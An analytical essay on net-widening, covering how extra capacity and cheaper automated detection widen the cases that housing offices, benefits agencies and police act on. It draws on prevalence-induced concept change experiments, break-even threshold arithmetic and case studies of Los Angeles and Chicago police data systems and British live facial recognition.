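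The sociologist Stanley Cohen gave the best-known account of how extra capacity can bring new people into the criminal justice system. From the 1960s, governments in Britain and North America set up programmes, such as community service and counselling for young people, to keep offenders out of court and prison. In *Visions of Social Control* (1985), Cohen argued that many of these programmes left prisons as full as before and brought in people whom officials would once have left alone. He compared the system to fishing nets, which became wider as they caught these new people and denser as officials intervened more intensively in the lives of those caught. New agencies also cast nets of their own.

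Greater capacity can change what counts as a case without anyone intending it. Suppose a police officer catches a teenager breaking a window. If she can only take him to court or tell him off, she will probably tell him off, because court seems excessive. Once the town has a counselling scheme, she refers him to it because that seems about right. The scheme's staff need clients and would rather work with a boy who broke a window than with one who robs people at knifepoint. The robber still goes to court, although the scheme was meant to keep people like him out of prison.

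In England and Wales, a 1967 law introduced the suspended prison sentence, largely to reduce the number of prisoners. Courts gave many suspended sentences to people whom they would otherwise have fined or put on probation. Some of these people offended again and went to prison to serve the suspended term.

Net-widening is stronger evidence than Erikson's court records that institutions fill new capacity with new kinds of case. But it is hard to measure, because researchers have to estimate what would have happened to each person without the programme. Maeve McMahon, a Canadian criminologist, argued in the early 1990s that critics had been too quick to find net-widening in Ontario, where imprisonment had fallen over the preceding decades.

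The housing office could check its own figures for this widening. Suppose it sends 500 eviction notices a year, then introduces a milder warning letter as an alternative and sends 300 of those a year. If each letter replaced a notice, notices should fall to about 200. If the office still sends 480, then about 280 of the letters went to tenants who would previously have heard nothing, assuming tenants' behaviour has not changed. Software that writes warning letters at almost no cost makes such widening easier.

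### Blue dots, threatening faces and research proposals

Erikson, Moynihan and Cohen wrote about institutions, where many things change at once. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues studied individuals in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018). They ran seven experiments with Harvard students and changed only how common the cases were.

In the first study, 21 students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, for half a second each. The colours ran from very purple to very blue, and the students had to decide whether each dot was blue. For one group, half of the dots came from the blue end throughout. For the other group, that share stayed at half for the first 200 dots, then fell in steps to 6 percent and remained there from dot 351 onwards. By the end, the second group was calling some dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The first group's judgements barely changed.

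The next three experiments tested how robust the effect was. The researchers told one group of students beforehand that blue dots would become less common, but the students' judgements still drifted. In another experiment, they asked some students to judge a given colour the same way each time, and offered some of those students a chance at a $10 bonus for being among the five most consistent. The instruction alone did not weaken the drift, and adding the bonus weakened it but did not stop it. Judgements also drifted about as much when the share of blue dots fell suddenly from 50 to 6 percent as when it fell gradually.

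In the fifth experiment, the share of blue dots rose instead, from 6 to 50 percent, and the students became less likely to call a dot blue. Concepts in these experiments expanded when true cases became rare and contracted when they became common, though people usually remember only the expansion.

For the sixth experiment, the researchers blended computer-generated faces to make a range that other people had rated from not very threatening to very threatening. They showed 48 students 800 of these faces and asked whether each person was a threat. When threatening faces became rare, students began to judge some faces threatening that they had previously judged harmless.

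The last experiment was the closest to office work. In it, 84 students acted as members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals, reading at their own pace. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it was a remedy for itching. At first a third of the proposals were clearly unethical, but for some students this share later fell to about 4 percent. Those students then rejected more of the ambiguous proposals. The effect is therefore unlikely to come entirely from tired eyes or colour perception.

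The findings suggest another reading of Erikson's records. When flagrant Quaker offences filled the court's time, ordinary misconduct may have looked minor by comparison, much as bluish dots stopped looking blue once blue dots were common. The magistrates may also simply have been too busy to deal with it, and the records aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

### What happens when software takes the easy cases

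Levari and colleagues did not vary capacity, since everyone within an experiment judged the same number of cases. If their results apply to a housing office, software will change what caseworkers count as a case only by changing the mix of files they see. Whether the category widens or narrows will depend on which files the software removes.

Suppose a caseworker reads 100 files a week, of which 40 are obvious sublets, 40 are obviously honest tenancies and 20 are doubtful. The office then lets software handle some of the easy ones.

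| Files the software takes | Files left for the caseworker | Obvious sublets among them | Likely effect on her judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 40 (40%) | No change |
| 36 obvious sublets | 64 | 4 (6%) | She calls more doubtful files sublets |
| 36 obviously honest tenancies | 64 | 40 (63%) | She calls fewer doubtful files sublets |
| 36 of each | 28 | 4 (14%) | Unclear |

The second and third rows describe offices that have automated the same number of decisions. In the second row, the office sends automatic notices in clear cases and leaves the rest to staff. After a few months of files with hardly any real sublets, the caseworker may start to find the nephew suspicious. In the third row, the office uses software to clear honest tenants, so she reads mostly bad cases and the nephew looks harmless.

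The last row is harder to predict, because nobody in these experiments removed both ends of the range at once. Range-frequency theory, which Albrecht and Spektor's *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2025) describes as an influential explanation of the drift, may be a guide. Under this theory, people judge a case partly by where it falls between the most extreme examples they have seen, and partly by how it ranks among recent ones. If the software removes equal numbers from both ends, a file in the middle stays in the middle, so the boundary might not move. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* also reports that Levari later reduced or eliminated the drift by making the remaining examples of the rare category more extreme. An office might therefore keep its caseworkers' judgments steadier by leaving a few blatant sublets in their trays.

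The same reasoning suggests that if the office lowers the software's threshold, staff may loosen their own standard too, although nobody has asked them to. The lower threshold sends them more weak cases, so true sublets become a smaller share of what they read.

### Telling people when they are wrong

Nobody told the students in the dots experiments whether their answers were right. This matters because earlier research had found the opposite pattern. For example, people searching simulated airport X-rays for guns and knives miss many more when weapons are rare. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, set out to explain the contradiction.

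Sixty people took part in an online experiment, and the analysis included 51 of them. Each person judged two sets of 600 dots, and in each set the share of blue dots dropped from 50 to 10 percent after the first 200. People were told whether each answer was right in one set but not in the other. Without feedback, they called more dots blue once blue was rare, as in the earlier research. With feedback, they called fewer dots blue and even missed some of the bluest ones.

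Lyu and colleagues suggest that people with and without feedback pay attention to different signals. Someone without feedback notices that she keeps answering "no", suspects that she has become too strict, and starts to say "yes" more often. Someone with feedback learns that most of her mistakes are false positives, which is almost inevitable when true cases are rare, and becomes more cautious about saying "yes".

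A second experiment with 48 people used rounded and bumpy shapes, and feedback again made people stricter. Without feedback, the category widened only for people who did that part first, while those who had just finished the part with feedback kept their stricter standard. *How one block of trials influences the next* (2022), a large online study of skin lesions, also found that the effects of feedback and prevalence can persist from one batch of cases to the next.

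Later work has confirmed the effect of feedback more firmly than the original drift towards a wider category. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked novices and medical professionals to identify abnormal white blood cells, which can be a sign of leukaemia. When abnormal cells became rarer, both groups became stricter about what they called abnormal if they received feedback, though the professionals less so. Without feedback, their judgements shifted little or not at all. The researchers describe the widening effect as weaker and less consistent across studies than the narrowing effect.

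*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews similar results for spotting hazards on the road. Withholding feedback again removed most of the tendency to miss rare cases, but did not make people see hazards that were not there. The drift may be strongest when a category has no clear standard behind it. There is no clear point where blue ends, whereas a cell is either abnormal or not, even if it is hard to tell which. "Illegally sublet flat" falls between the two, and "suspicious behaviour" is much closer to blue because its standard is less clear.

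Social expectations may matter too. Albrecht and Spektor cite studies in which people's judgements of thinness drifted for women's bodies but not for men's.

### Do machines drift in the same way?

Albrecht and Spektor also tested a small neural network that reads examples in sequence and keeps some memory of earlier ones. They trained it to sort numbers into two categories, one of which became rare halfway through. The network's judgments shifted in the opposite direction from people's. On a test set where one category was rare, it recognised only 61 percent of that category's members but nearly all of the common category's. This would be expected of a system that learns by reducing its total errors, since guessing the common category is usually right.

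Their network was tiny compared with a modern language model. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tests language models that judge whether text is safe. Most of them kept the same verdict on most samples even when the researchers added new context, and they were more likely to change it on samples with unusual wording. This suggests that their verdicts have some stability, perhaps even when they should change. But the researchers did not make unsafe texts rarer over a long run of cases, so they did not test for the drift that Levari and colleagues found in people.

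Whether a model's judgments drift probably depends on how an organisation uses it. If the model judges every file in a separate session, it has no memory of earlier files, so a run of honest tenants cannot affect its next answer. If it reads hundreds of files in one session, earlier files could influence later answers. If the organisation retrains the model on its caseworkers' decisions, the model can pick up their drift even if it has none of its own.

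### From students to caseworkers

The laboratory results may not apply to organisations. The students judged hundreds of cases in a single sitting, with little at stake. A caseworker has a written rule, colleagues to consult and months to get used to a change, and her decision can leave someone homeless. These differences could weaken the drift, though slow changes over several years might be harder for her to notice.

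Some evidence suggests that the order of cases affects professionals' decisions. Levari and colleagues cite a study of asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires, in which US asylum judges were slightly more likely to refuse an applicant just after granting asylum to the previous one. However, this is an effect of one case on the next, not a lasting change in what the judges counted as a valid claim.

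Feedback is probably the biggest difference. Lyu and colleagues point out that complete, immediate feedback is often impossible in practice, since an organisation that knew the right answers would not need anyone to judge the cases. The feedback it does get is usually one-sided. The housing office learns about some false positives when tenants appeal, but it rarely learns about the sublets it missed. If wronged tenants appeal often and the caseworker who made the decision hears the results, she may become more careful. If few tenants appeal, or a separate legal team handles the appeals, she is in much the same position as the students who never found out whether a dot was blue.

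Lyu and colleagues suggest slipping cases with known answers into an expert's normal work and giving immediate feedback on them. A housing office could do this with old files it has already investigated thoroughly. It could also use those files to check whether the caseworkers' standard had moved, as with a retrained network.

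## What happens to the threshold when each case becomes cheaper to handle?

Caseworkers' standards can drift unnoticed, but a manager may also lower the threshold deliberately because each case costs less to handle. Most offices will leave a doubtful file alone if it takes two days of staff time, but they may think it worth pursuing if software can deal with it for the price of a letter.

Police surveillance is an older example. In *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, Bankston and Soltani treated the expense of tracking people as a protection for their privacy. The Dish's *Digital Stakeouts Are Dirt Cheap* (2014) reports that they put the cost of secretly following one person at $250 an hour on foot and $275 by car. In the Supreme Court case United States v. Jones, police had used a GPS device to track a man for 28 days. Following him by car around the clock would have cost about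 $185,000, so police would have to be very interested in a suspect to do it. In *The Cost of Surveillance*, Soltani (2014) describes a legal test he and Bankston proposed, based on whether a new technique makes tracking ten times cheaper.

### The break-even threshold

Suppose a manager at the housing office sets the threshold purely by costs and benefits. A correct notice gets a flat back, which is worth b to the office. Each case costs c to handle, whether the notice is right or wrong. A wrong notice does harm h to the tenant, who has to collect documents, take time off work and perhaps pay for advice. The office bears a share s of that harm, for instance through compensation. If s is 0, the tenant bears all of it, and if s is 1, the office does.

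Let p be the probability that the flat really is sublet. On average, a notice gains the office pb, costs it (1 − p)sh in mistakes and costs c to handle. The office comes out ahead if pb − (1 − p)sh − c is greater than zero, which means that p must exceed

p* = (c + sh) / (b + sh)

This is the break-even threshold. Suppose b is €1,000, h is €600, and software cuts the cost of a case from €400 to €20.

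| Share of the harm the office bears | Threshold at €400 a case | Threshold at €20 a case |
|---|---|---|
| None (s = 0) | 40% | 2% |
| A tenth (s = 0.1) | 43% | 8% |
| Half (s = 0.5) | 54% | 25% |
| All (s = 1) | 62.5% | 39% |

Computer scientists have used similar rules for decades. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes Charles Elkan's 2001 rule, which weighs the cost of missed cases against that of false positives.

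The formula gives the threshold at which acting becomes financially worthwhile, but an office may have other reasons to set a higher one. If the law requires evidence that makes subletting more likely than not, the threshold stays at 50 percent however cheap notices become, and the savings can only increase reach. An office in the first row of the table would still have a strong financial reason to want a looser law. Lowering the threshold has no effect if no flat has a score between the old threshold and the new one.

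### Who pays for mistakes

Even if the cost of handling a case falls almost to zero, the threshold cannot fall below sh/(b + sh). This floor is 37.5 percent for an office that bears all the harm and zero for one that bears none, so the second office will eventually gain from sending a notice to almost anyone.

If a flat has a 10 percent chance of being sublet and each case costs €20 to handle, an office that bears none of the harm makes an average of €80 by sending the notice. The average harm to the tenant is €540, because there is a 90 percent chance that she has done nothing wrong. The notice therefore does far more harm than good, even though the office profits from sending it.

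Some of the savings from automation may also come from passing costs on to other people. If the office stops visiting flats and makes tenants prove where they live, the tenants do part of the investigation. Suppose this raises the harm of a wrong notice from €600 to €900. The threshold is still 2 percent for an office that bears none of the harm, but for one that bears all of it, the threshold falls only to 48 percent instead of 39.

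In debt collection, wrong demands can bring in money, since some people will pay a small amount they do not owe because fighting the demand is too much trouble. If an agency collects an average of €20 from each wrong demand and spends €20 on each case, it breaks even on people who have no chance of owing anything. The temptation to pursue such cases is greatest in schemes that send very large numbers of demands, as Robodebt did.

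Compensation would raise the threshold, but only as far as people claim it. If an office fully compensates everyone who wins an appeal, but only one in ten wrongly accused tenants appeals, then s is about 0.1 and the office's threshold is still only 8 percent. Paying compensation automatically whenever the office withdraws a notice would raise the threshold further, though it might make officials reluctant to admit mistakes.

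### Working down a ranked list

When an agency works down a ranked list until its money runs out, making each case cheaper to handle automatically lowers the threshold. For example, a hypothetical national benefits agency ranks 250,000 claims by the risk of overpayment. Of the 10,000 riskiest claims, 60 percent are overpaid, compared with 20 percent of the next 40,000 and 4 percent of the remaining 200,000.

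| Claims the agency acts on | True cases | False positives | Precision | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6,000 | 4,000 | 60% | 27% |
| 50,000 | 14,000 | 36,000 | 28% | 64% |
| 250,000 | 22,000 | 228,000 | 8.8% | 100% |

Average precision overstates how accurate the last expansion is. When the agency goes from 50,000 claims to 250,000, it adds 8,000 true cases and 192,000 false positives, or 24 wrong demands for every correct one.

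With the housing office's figures, an agency that bears none of the harm still profits from that expansion. It gains €8 million and spends €4 million, while the people it wrongly accuses suffer harm worth about €115 million. An agency that bore all the harm would stop after the first 10,000 claims. At the old cost of €400 a case, it would not have acted on any of them, because even the riskiest group falls just short of its 62.5 percent threshold. Cheaper cases would therefore benefit this agency, since it could recover overpayments that had cost too much to pursue.

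When data costs less to collect, a system can check more facts about each person, which can add false positives even if the threshold stays the same. In *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, Pollanen (2025) considers a system that checks 1,000 facts about each person, such as places visited or purchases made. An innocent person has a 0.5 percent chance of matching a suspicious pattern on each one. The system flags anyone with at least 15 matches. An innocent person has practically no chance of matching 15 particular facts, but any 15 of the 1,000 count, and innocent people have five matches on average. In a city of a million innocent people, the system would flag about 226.

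If the agency later collects 2,000 facts about each person and still requires 15 matches, the same calculation gives more than 80,000 false alerts. It would have to require about 23 matches to bring the number back to a few hundred. Pollanen's results are mathematical proofs, and he did not test them on a working surveillance system. The basic calculation also treats matches as independent, though someone who visits one suspicious place may well visit the shop next door.

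### When a flag counts as an action

The housing office's threshold determines who gets a notice, so lowering it widens the category. Other thresholds only determine which files a caseworker reads. If she reads 1,000 extra files and closes 900 of them the same afternoon without the tenants ever hearing about it, the office has checked more files but has not treated those 900 tenants any differently.

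Often, though, a flag has consequences of its own. An agency may hold back a payment until someone has looked at the claim. The flag may stay on file after a caseworker has cleared the person, so that the next official starts out suspicious, or it may end up in the data that engineers use to retrain the model. The agency then treats flagged people differently from everyone else, so "flagged" has become a category it acts on. A lower threshold puts more people in that category even if the number of final penalties stays the same.

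An agency could check whether being flagged affects people it later clears by comparing them with people who scored just below the threshold. If the cleared group waits longer for payments or faces more checks over the next year, being flagged has affected them.

Some people would object that a stranger reading about their household is already an intrusion. This is a reasonable view of privacy, but it would count every extra search as a widening of the category, so the term would no longer distinguish an office that reads more files from one that accuses more people.

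### More capacity or better predictions?

Suppose the benefits agency keeps acting on 50,000 claims and spends its money on a better model, which raises the number of true cases among them from 14,000 to 19,000. Precision rises from 28 to 38 percent, and 5,000 fewer people get a wrongful demand.

However, only 22,000 of the claims are overpaid. If the agency acts on 50,000, at least 28,000 people will get a wrongful demand even if the model is perfect. If it acts on all 250,000, only 8.8 percent of its demands will be correct, whichever model it uses. Better predictions protect people only if the agency leaves some of its capacity unused.

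Research on public programmes often finds that expanding capacity does more good than improving prediction. Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, compares the benefit of serving slightly more people with the benefit of slightly better predictions. In one of his models, the benefit of serving more people is larger by a factor of about γ/α, where α is the share of the population that the programme can serve and γ² is the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictor explains. If a programme can serve 1 percent of people and its predictor explains 1 percent of the variation, then γ is 0.1 and extra capacity is worth about ten times as much as better prediction. Intuitively, if most students would benefit from tutoring, it is better to tutor two of them than to spend the money working out which one would benefit more.

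These results are proofs about simplified statistical models, and Perdomo limits them to programmes that hand out something good. He points out that when an action can hurt people, predictions can also identify those the programme should leave alone. For his programmes, h in the break-even formula is close to zero, so it hardly matters who bears the harm.

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues tested their 2025 model on the records of 274,515 German jobseekers. Their predictor explained 15 percent of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed. To reach three quarters of the people most at risk, an employment office would have to screen a share of jobseekers about 25 percentage points larger than the at-risk share. If 15 percent of jobseekers were in the at-risk group, the office would screen about 40 percent of all jobseekers, and only about 28 percent of those screened would belong to the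 group. That is acceptable if the others get an unnecessary meeting with an adviser, but much worse if they get a fraud investigation.

Chan and colleagues prove that the best threshold depends on capacity. They model services, such as hospital screening, that send alerts to people with high risk scores. In one example, each of 100 people has a 10 percent chance of asking for an appointment unprompted and a 60 percent chance after an alert. With 10 appointments, the service does best by alerting the 30 people with the highest scores. With 40 appointments it should alert 60 people, and with enough for every possible request it should alert everyone. The proofs use an approximation that becomes exact as the system grows.

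The researchers also ran a simulation with records from eight New York hospitals, where a physician assistant checks patients who may have sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Fixed thresholds lost up to 40 percent of the benefit that the best threshold achieved. The researchers based the probability that an alert leads to a check on discussions with a clinician, and they did not run a trial on the wards.

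In this model, a false positive does no harm beyond using up an appointment, so lowering the threshold to fill spare appointments is good practice in a screening programme. If the benefits agency followed the same rule, it would send 228,000 wrongful demands.

Whether an agency prefers more capacity to better data also depends on how it measures success. Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026), in *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, simulated a cash programme using survey data from 4,694 Ethiopian households. When they counted the poor households that received money, adding places usually did more good than collecting data on more households. When they gave extra weight to helping the very poorest, better data mattered more over much of the range. An enforcement agency that counts recovered payments will probably also favour volume, while one that subtracts the harm from wrongful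 demands has more reason to invest in accuracy.

### Reviewers, courts and patrol cars

Software often makes only one step cheaper. Suppose the housing office used to spend €400 on each case, including €100 on detection, which now costs almost nothing. If a caseworker still has to do €300 of work on the file, the break-even threshold for an office that bears none of the harm falls from 40 to 30 percent, which is still far above 2 percent. Court capacity can also limit evictions, since a court that can hear 5,000 eviction cases a year cannot evict 50,000 tenants.

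Human review limits volume only if reviewers keep spending as much time on each case. If the benefits agency's staff used to spend an hour on each of 10,000 claims and must now get through 250,000 in the same total time, they have less than two and a half minutes for each, though the agency can still truthfully say that a person looks at every case. Courts don't limit volume much either if a demand takes effect unless the recipient objects. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects AI agents to take on more of the work of interpreting, administering and enforcing law, which could remove some of these bottlenecks.

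Field data from Chicago show what happens when detection grows but the number of responders does not. The city's police used ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that detects likely gunfire, and sent officers to the scene of each detection. *The Effect of ShotSpotter Technology on Police Response Times* (2023), an early version of a study by Topper and Ferrazares, reports about 70 of these dispatches a day. In *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, Topper and Ferrazares (2024) used the system's gradual introduction across police districts to estimate its effect on emergency calls. Dispatchers took 23 percent longer to send officers to 911 calls, and officers arrived 13 percent later. Arrests also became less likely.

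Alerts from ShotSpotter, a gunshot detection system, took officers away from 911 calls, although nobody had decided that those calls were less important. According to a research summary from the US Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs, ShotSpotter led to faster responses to gunfire and no increase in enforcement compared with 911 calls. So easier detection can change which cases an organisation neglects without increasing the number of people it punishes.

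### Too many alerts

A lower threshold in the software has little effect if officials ignore the extra flags. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge who follows an algorithm's advice less often as it labels more defendants high-risk. Raji and Liu prove that, if judges behave like this, a trial that shows the advice in only half of each judge's cases will overstate the advice's effect. An agency that tests a new system on a small scale could therefore overestimate how much its staff will cooperate when the system is used more widely.

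Raji and Liu assumed this behaviour rather than observing it. They also ran simulations with data from an experiment on bail decisions in Wisconsin, but used their own model to generate the judges' reactions. They acknowledge that the evidence on overloaded officials is mixed, as does *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). Some studies suggest that people who are short of time rely on the algorithm too much, because checking its advice takes effort.

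*An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025) reports that public health reviewers who received thousands of alerts a day stopped using them and went back to inspecting the data by hand and following their intuition. When the alerts were uninteresting, the reviewers could not tell whether the day was calm or the threshold was wrong. When the alerts were tuned to match their expectations, the system often caught only the kinds of anomaly they already knew about. However, these reviewers were looking for odd data points and had no quota to meet. A fraud investigator whose manager counts closed cases might find it easier to approve each flag than to ignore it.

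An agency can tell which of these is happening by recording how often staff overrule the software. If staff agreed with 60 percent of flags when precision was 60 percent, and still agree with 60 percent after precision has fallen to 28 percent, they are approving many cases they would once have rejected.

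## Has automation widened whom the police act on?

Police forces now use software to search their records, look for faces in crowds and check passing cars. In Los Angeles and Chicago, cheaper data processing brought new kinds of people into police records and gave officers new uses for records they already had. Facial recognition cameras in Britain have mostly helped police find people they already wanted, but officers also use them to check on people whom nobody is trying to arrest.

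### From searches to alerts in Los Angeles

*Big Data Surveillance* (2017) is one of the first detailed accounts from inside a data-driven police force. Sarah Brayne, a sociologist, spent two and a half years studying the Los Angeles Police Department. She interviewed and observed 75 people, and went back to 31 of them to follow how new tools spread. She also rode in patrol cars and a helicopter, and sat with analysts as they answered detectives' queries. Some divisions adopted the software during her fieldwork, so she could see how their work changed. She chose Los Angeles because its police were ahead of most forces in using data, so her findings may not describe a typical force.

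Brayne thought some of the changes were fairly minor. Officers had always judged who was risky and where crime was likely, and now they had numbers to go with their judgements. The move from searches to automatic alerts mattered more. A detective used to look up a car each time he wanted to know about it. With an alert, he gets a message whenever a matching record arrives. He might have time for twenty searches a day, but he can leave hundreds of alerts running, so his working hours no longer limit how many people he can watch.

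The biggest changes were that the department began to use records from institutions that had nothing to do with crime, and that its databases came to include people no officer had ever stopped, questioned or arrested. Palantir's software could link a suspect to his relatives, housemates and car. Brayne describes this as a lower threshold for inclusion. A suspect's sister may never notice that she is in the database, and being there does not by itself change how police treat her. But once a detective sets an alert on her car, the police are watching her.

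Officers often collected information without knowing what they would use it for. When they spoke to someone in the street, they filled in a card with the person's address, vehicle, appearance and companions. One supervisor told Brayne that "these things come into play later on in ways you could never even imagine".

The cards also fed a points system called Operation LASER, which began in 2011. In a poor division with a history of high crime, analysts gave people five points for each of four criteria: a violent criminal history, a known gang affiliation, an earlier arrest with a handgun, and being on parole or probation. Every contact with the police added one more point. A man on probation with an old handgun arrest would start with ten points. If officers stopped him ten times for jaywalking or forgetting to signal, he would have twenty, as many as someone who met all four criteria. His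 high score would encourage further stops, although the police had learned nothing new about whether he was violent.

This feedback could widen the group of "chronic offenders" without any change to the rules. But the department lacked the resources to follow everyone on the list, so it concentrated on those with the most points. Brayne did not count how many people officers stopped because of their scores, so the size of the effect is unknown.

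In Los Angeles, much of the demand for better data came before the software. After a court ordered California to reduce its prison population, the state made local agencies responsible for supervising many released prisoners. About 500 extra people a month were released into Los Angeles County, and agencies wanted a way to rank them by risk. Officers also said they adopted the points system partly to comply with the law, because they did not want to appear to be targeting people by race or simply compiling a list of gang members. The inclusion of people with no police contact fits the capacity explanation better, because it depended on a platform, originally meant for national defence, that could link records the department had kept separate.

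Los Angeles ended Operation LASER in 2019, after an audit criticised how inconsistently officers chose people for it. In 2020 the city stopped using PredPol, which marked small areas on a map where it predicted crime. PredPol's maker later renamed itself Geolitica. In 2023 SoundThinking, which makes the ShotSpotter gunshot detectors, bought parts of Geolitica to build into a product called ResourceRouter, according to *Algorithmic crime prevention*.

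Many American forces now also share networks of number-plate cameras from companies such as Flock. *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026), an October issue of the daily surveillance newsletter Crow's Nest, linked to a report that an intelligence-sharing centre in Orange County had told police to monitor people who opposed Flock. If officers followed that advice, they monitored people because they opposed the cameras. The same issue reported that the executive of Ulster County, New York, had barred county agencies from using Flock cameras.

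### Chicago's list of people at risk

Chicago's police used a model to predict who would shoot someone or be shot in the next 18 months. The first versions, from 2012, produced the Strategic Subject List. In a 2013 pilot, the police used a list of 426 people. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020), 399,412 people had a score by July 2018. That is about one for every seven Chicago residents, though some may have lived elsewhere.

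These figures count different groups, so the almost thousandfold difference between them does not measure how much the list grew. The 426 people were those the early model rated most at risk. The later figure, 399,412, includes everyone with a score, high or low. The police did not put all of these people under special measures, and the inspector general does not give a cut-off that would show how many they treated as high-risk.

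The later model scored everyone the police had arrested in the previous four years for any reason, which could include speeding. Although the model was also meant to predict victims, it would not score someone with a gunshot wound and no arrests. The police said they had no unique identifier for victims, because people received one only when officers arrested and fingerprinted them. As with the housing office's form, the records determined which people the system could score.

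The clearest widening was in what the police used the scores for. One programme offered to connect people at risk with social services, but also exposed them to harsher charges if police arrested them again. District commanders could use scores to help select repeat offenders for tougher prosecution. From March 2015 officers mentioned scores in arrest reports, and that July the department agreed to share the scores with the county sheriff. Prosecutors and the mayor's office also sometimes received them. Every sworn officer could look up a score, and nobody monitored what they did with it.

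Even senior officers were unsure what the scores meant. One district commander estimated that about 95 percent of people with a score were gang members or associates, but the department had confirmed only 16.3 percent as gang members. An officer who shared the commander's belief might treat a man with one minor arrest as a gang member just because he had a score.

In *Predictions Put into Practice* (2016), Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood of the RAND Corporation found that the 426 people on the pilot's list were no less likely to be shot than similar people who were not on it, but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suggested that officers may have used the list for leads when investigating shootings, as well as to prevent violence.

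Chicago police wanted to prevent shootings before they had the model, but several uses of the scores came after it. Once the police had a score for everyone with a recent arrest, they could attach it to a report or send it to another agency with almost no extra work. This sequence is consistent with capacity encouraging new uses, though the inspector general did not find a document in which officials gave that reason.

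In January 2019 the department replaced the list with a new model that sorted people into risk tiers and no longer used drug arrests or gang affiliation. By March, 313,513 people had a tier. The number may have fallen partly because the old list had kept people who should have dropped off after four years without an arrest.

The police also shut down the new model on 1 November 2019. The inspector general had found many faults, including scores that had not been updated for almost two and a half years and a failure to distinguish arrests from convictions. The department had also spent $3.8 million in federal grants, and the last funding period ended in September 2019. It had no plan to pay for the system afterwards and had never received the algorithm from the university that ran it. The timing suggests that money and dependence on outsiders mattered at least as much as the faults. The programme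 of notifying people at risk continued. Officers referred people to it by other means, and those people could still face harsher charges.

### How facial recognition works in a crowd

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people in a public place with photographs on a watchlist of people the police want to find. The software turns each face into numbers and uses them to score how similar it is to each face on the list. If a score passes a threshold, officers receive an alert, compare the two pictures and decide whether to approach the person. If there is no match, the system immediately deletes the person's facial data.

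In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal considered an early British trial of live facial recognition. South Wales Police had used the cameras about 50 times and may have scanned around 500,000 faces. Its watchlists usually held 400 to 800 people, and the system could hold at most 2,000 images, which the judges understood to be a limit of the technology rather than one of principle. The lists included suspects, people wanted on warrants, missing and vulnerable people, and people of possible interest for intelligence purposes.

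When police used facial recognition cameras in a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017, they hardly had to choose which suspects to look for. They loaded photographs of one person suspected of a serious crime, 382 people wanted on warrants and 536 other suspects, in effect everyone suspected of a crime in the force's area. An officer working from memory could look for only a few of these people, and would probably concentrate on the most dangerous. The cameras produced ten possible matches, eight of them correct, and the police made two arrests.

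Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who said the cameras had scanned him that day, challenged the trial and won on appeal. The judges objected that individual officers had too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. They accepted criteria such as being suspected of an offence or wanted on a warrant, but the policy also let the force list anyone it wanted intelligence about, which they considered too subjective. The policy also did not limit where the cameras could go. The court did not say that facial recognition was unlawful in itself, or tell the police exactly what their rules should be.

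### Who can be on a London watchlist?

The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, adopted its current policy on live facial recognition cameras in September 2024. The High Court judgment in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026) sets out the policy's rules in detail. The police can use the cameras in three situations, each with its own list.

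| Reason for using the cameras | People who can be on the list |
|---|---|
| An area with a lot of crime | Suspects in the kinds of crime common there, suspects in serious crimes anywhere, people wanted by the courts, and some people under court orders or public protection arrangements |
| A security operation at an event or important infrastructure | Similar groups, plus people with terrorism convictions and people banned from the area |
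| Intelligence that a particular person is likely to be there | Suspects in serious crimes, people wanted by the courts, offenders under public protection arrangements, missing or vulnerable people, and some victims of serious crime |

There is a separate list for places where missing people are likely to be. None of these lists has a general category for people of interest, so the written rules are narrower than those in the South Wales trial. The rules still cover minor crime, because theft and damage to property can put someone on a high-crime area's list. The Metropolitan Police reported using the cameras in 2024 to catch 540 people wanted for offences from shoplifting to rape.

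At least a quarter of the areas in a police district will count as high-crime areas under the definition. An area a few hundred metres across qualifies if either its crime rate or the rise in crime there is in the top quarter for the local police district. Up to half of areas could qualify if the places with the most crime are not those where it is rising fastest. If crime halved everywhere, the same share would still qualify. This resembles Erikson's suggestion that a community keeps finding enough deviance to fill the places available, although here a written rule sets the quota. Senior officers must still decide that each deployment is proportionate, and they have a limited number of cameras.

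Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo argued that the Met's facial recognition policy let police use the cameras in almost any busy part of London. Thompson, a youth worker, had been stopped in 2024 after the system mistook him for his brother. Carlo runs the campaign group Big Brother Watch. The High Court rejected their claim in April 2026, and *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* (Starkey, 2026) reported that an appeal would follow. The judges were deciding whether the rules were clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions, so a wide power could pass the test if it had clear limits. They declined to consider the possible consequences of permanent cameras.

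### Longer lists and a higher threshold

A longer watchlist increases the chance of a false match, even if the threshold stays the same, because the software compares every passer-by with more people. Holgate and Farbey cite tests by the National Physical Laboratory, a British measurement institute. With 1,000 people on the list, about one in 60,000 innocent passers-by would cause a false alert, compared with one in 6,000 when the list had 10,000. At those rates, scanning three million people would produce about 50 false alerts with the shorter list and 500 with the longer one.

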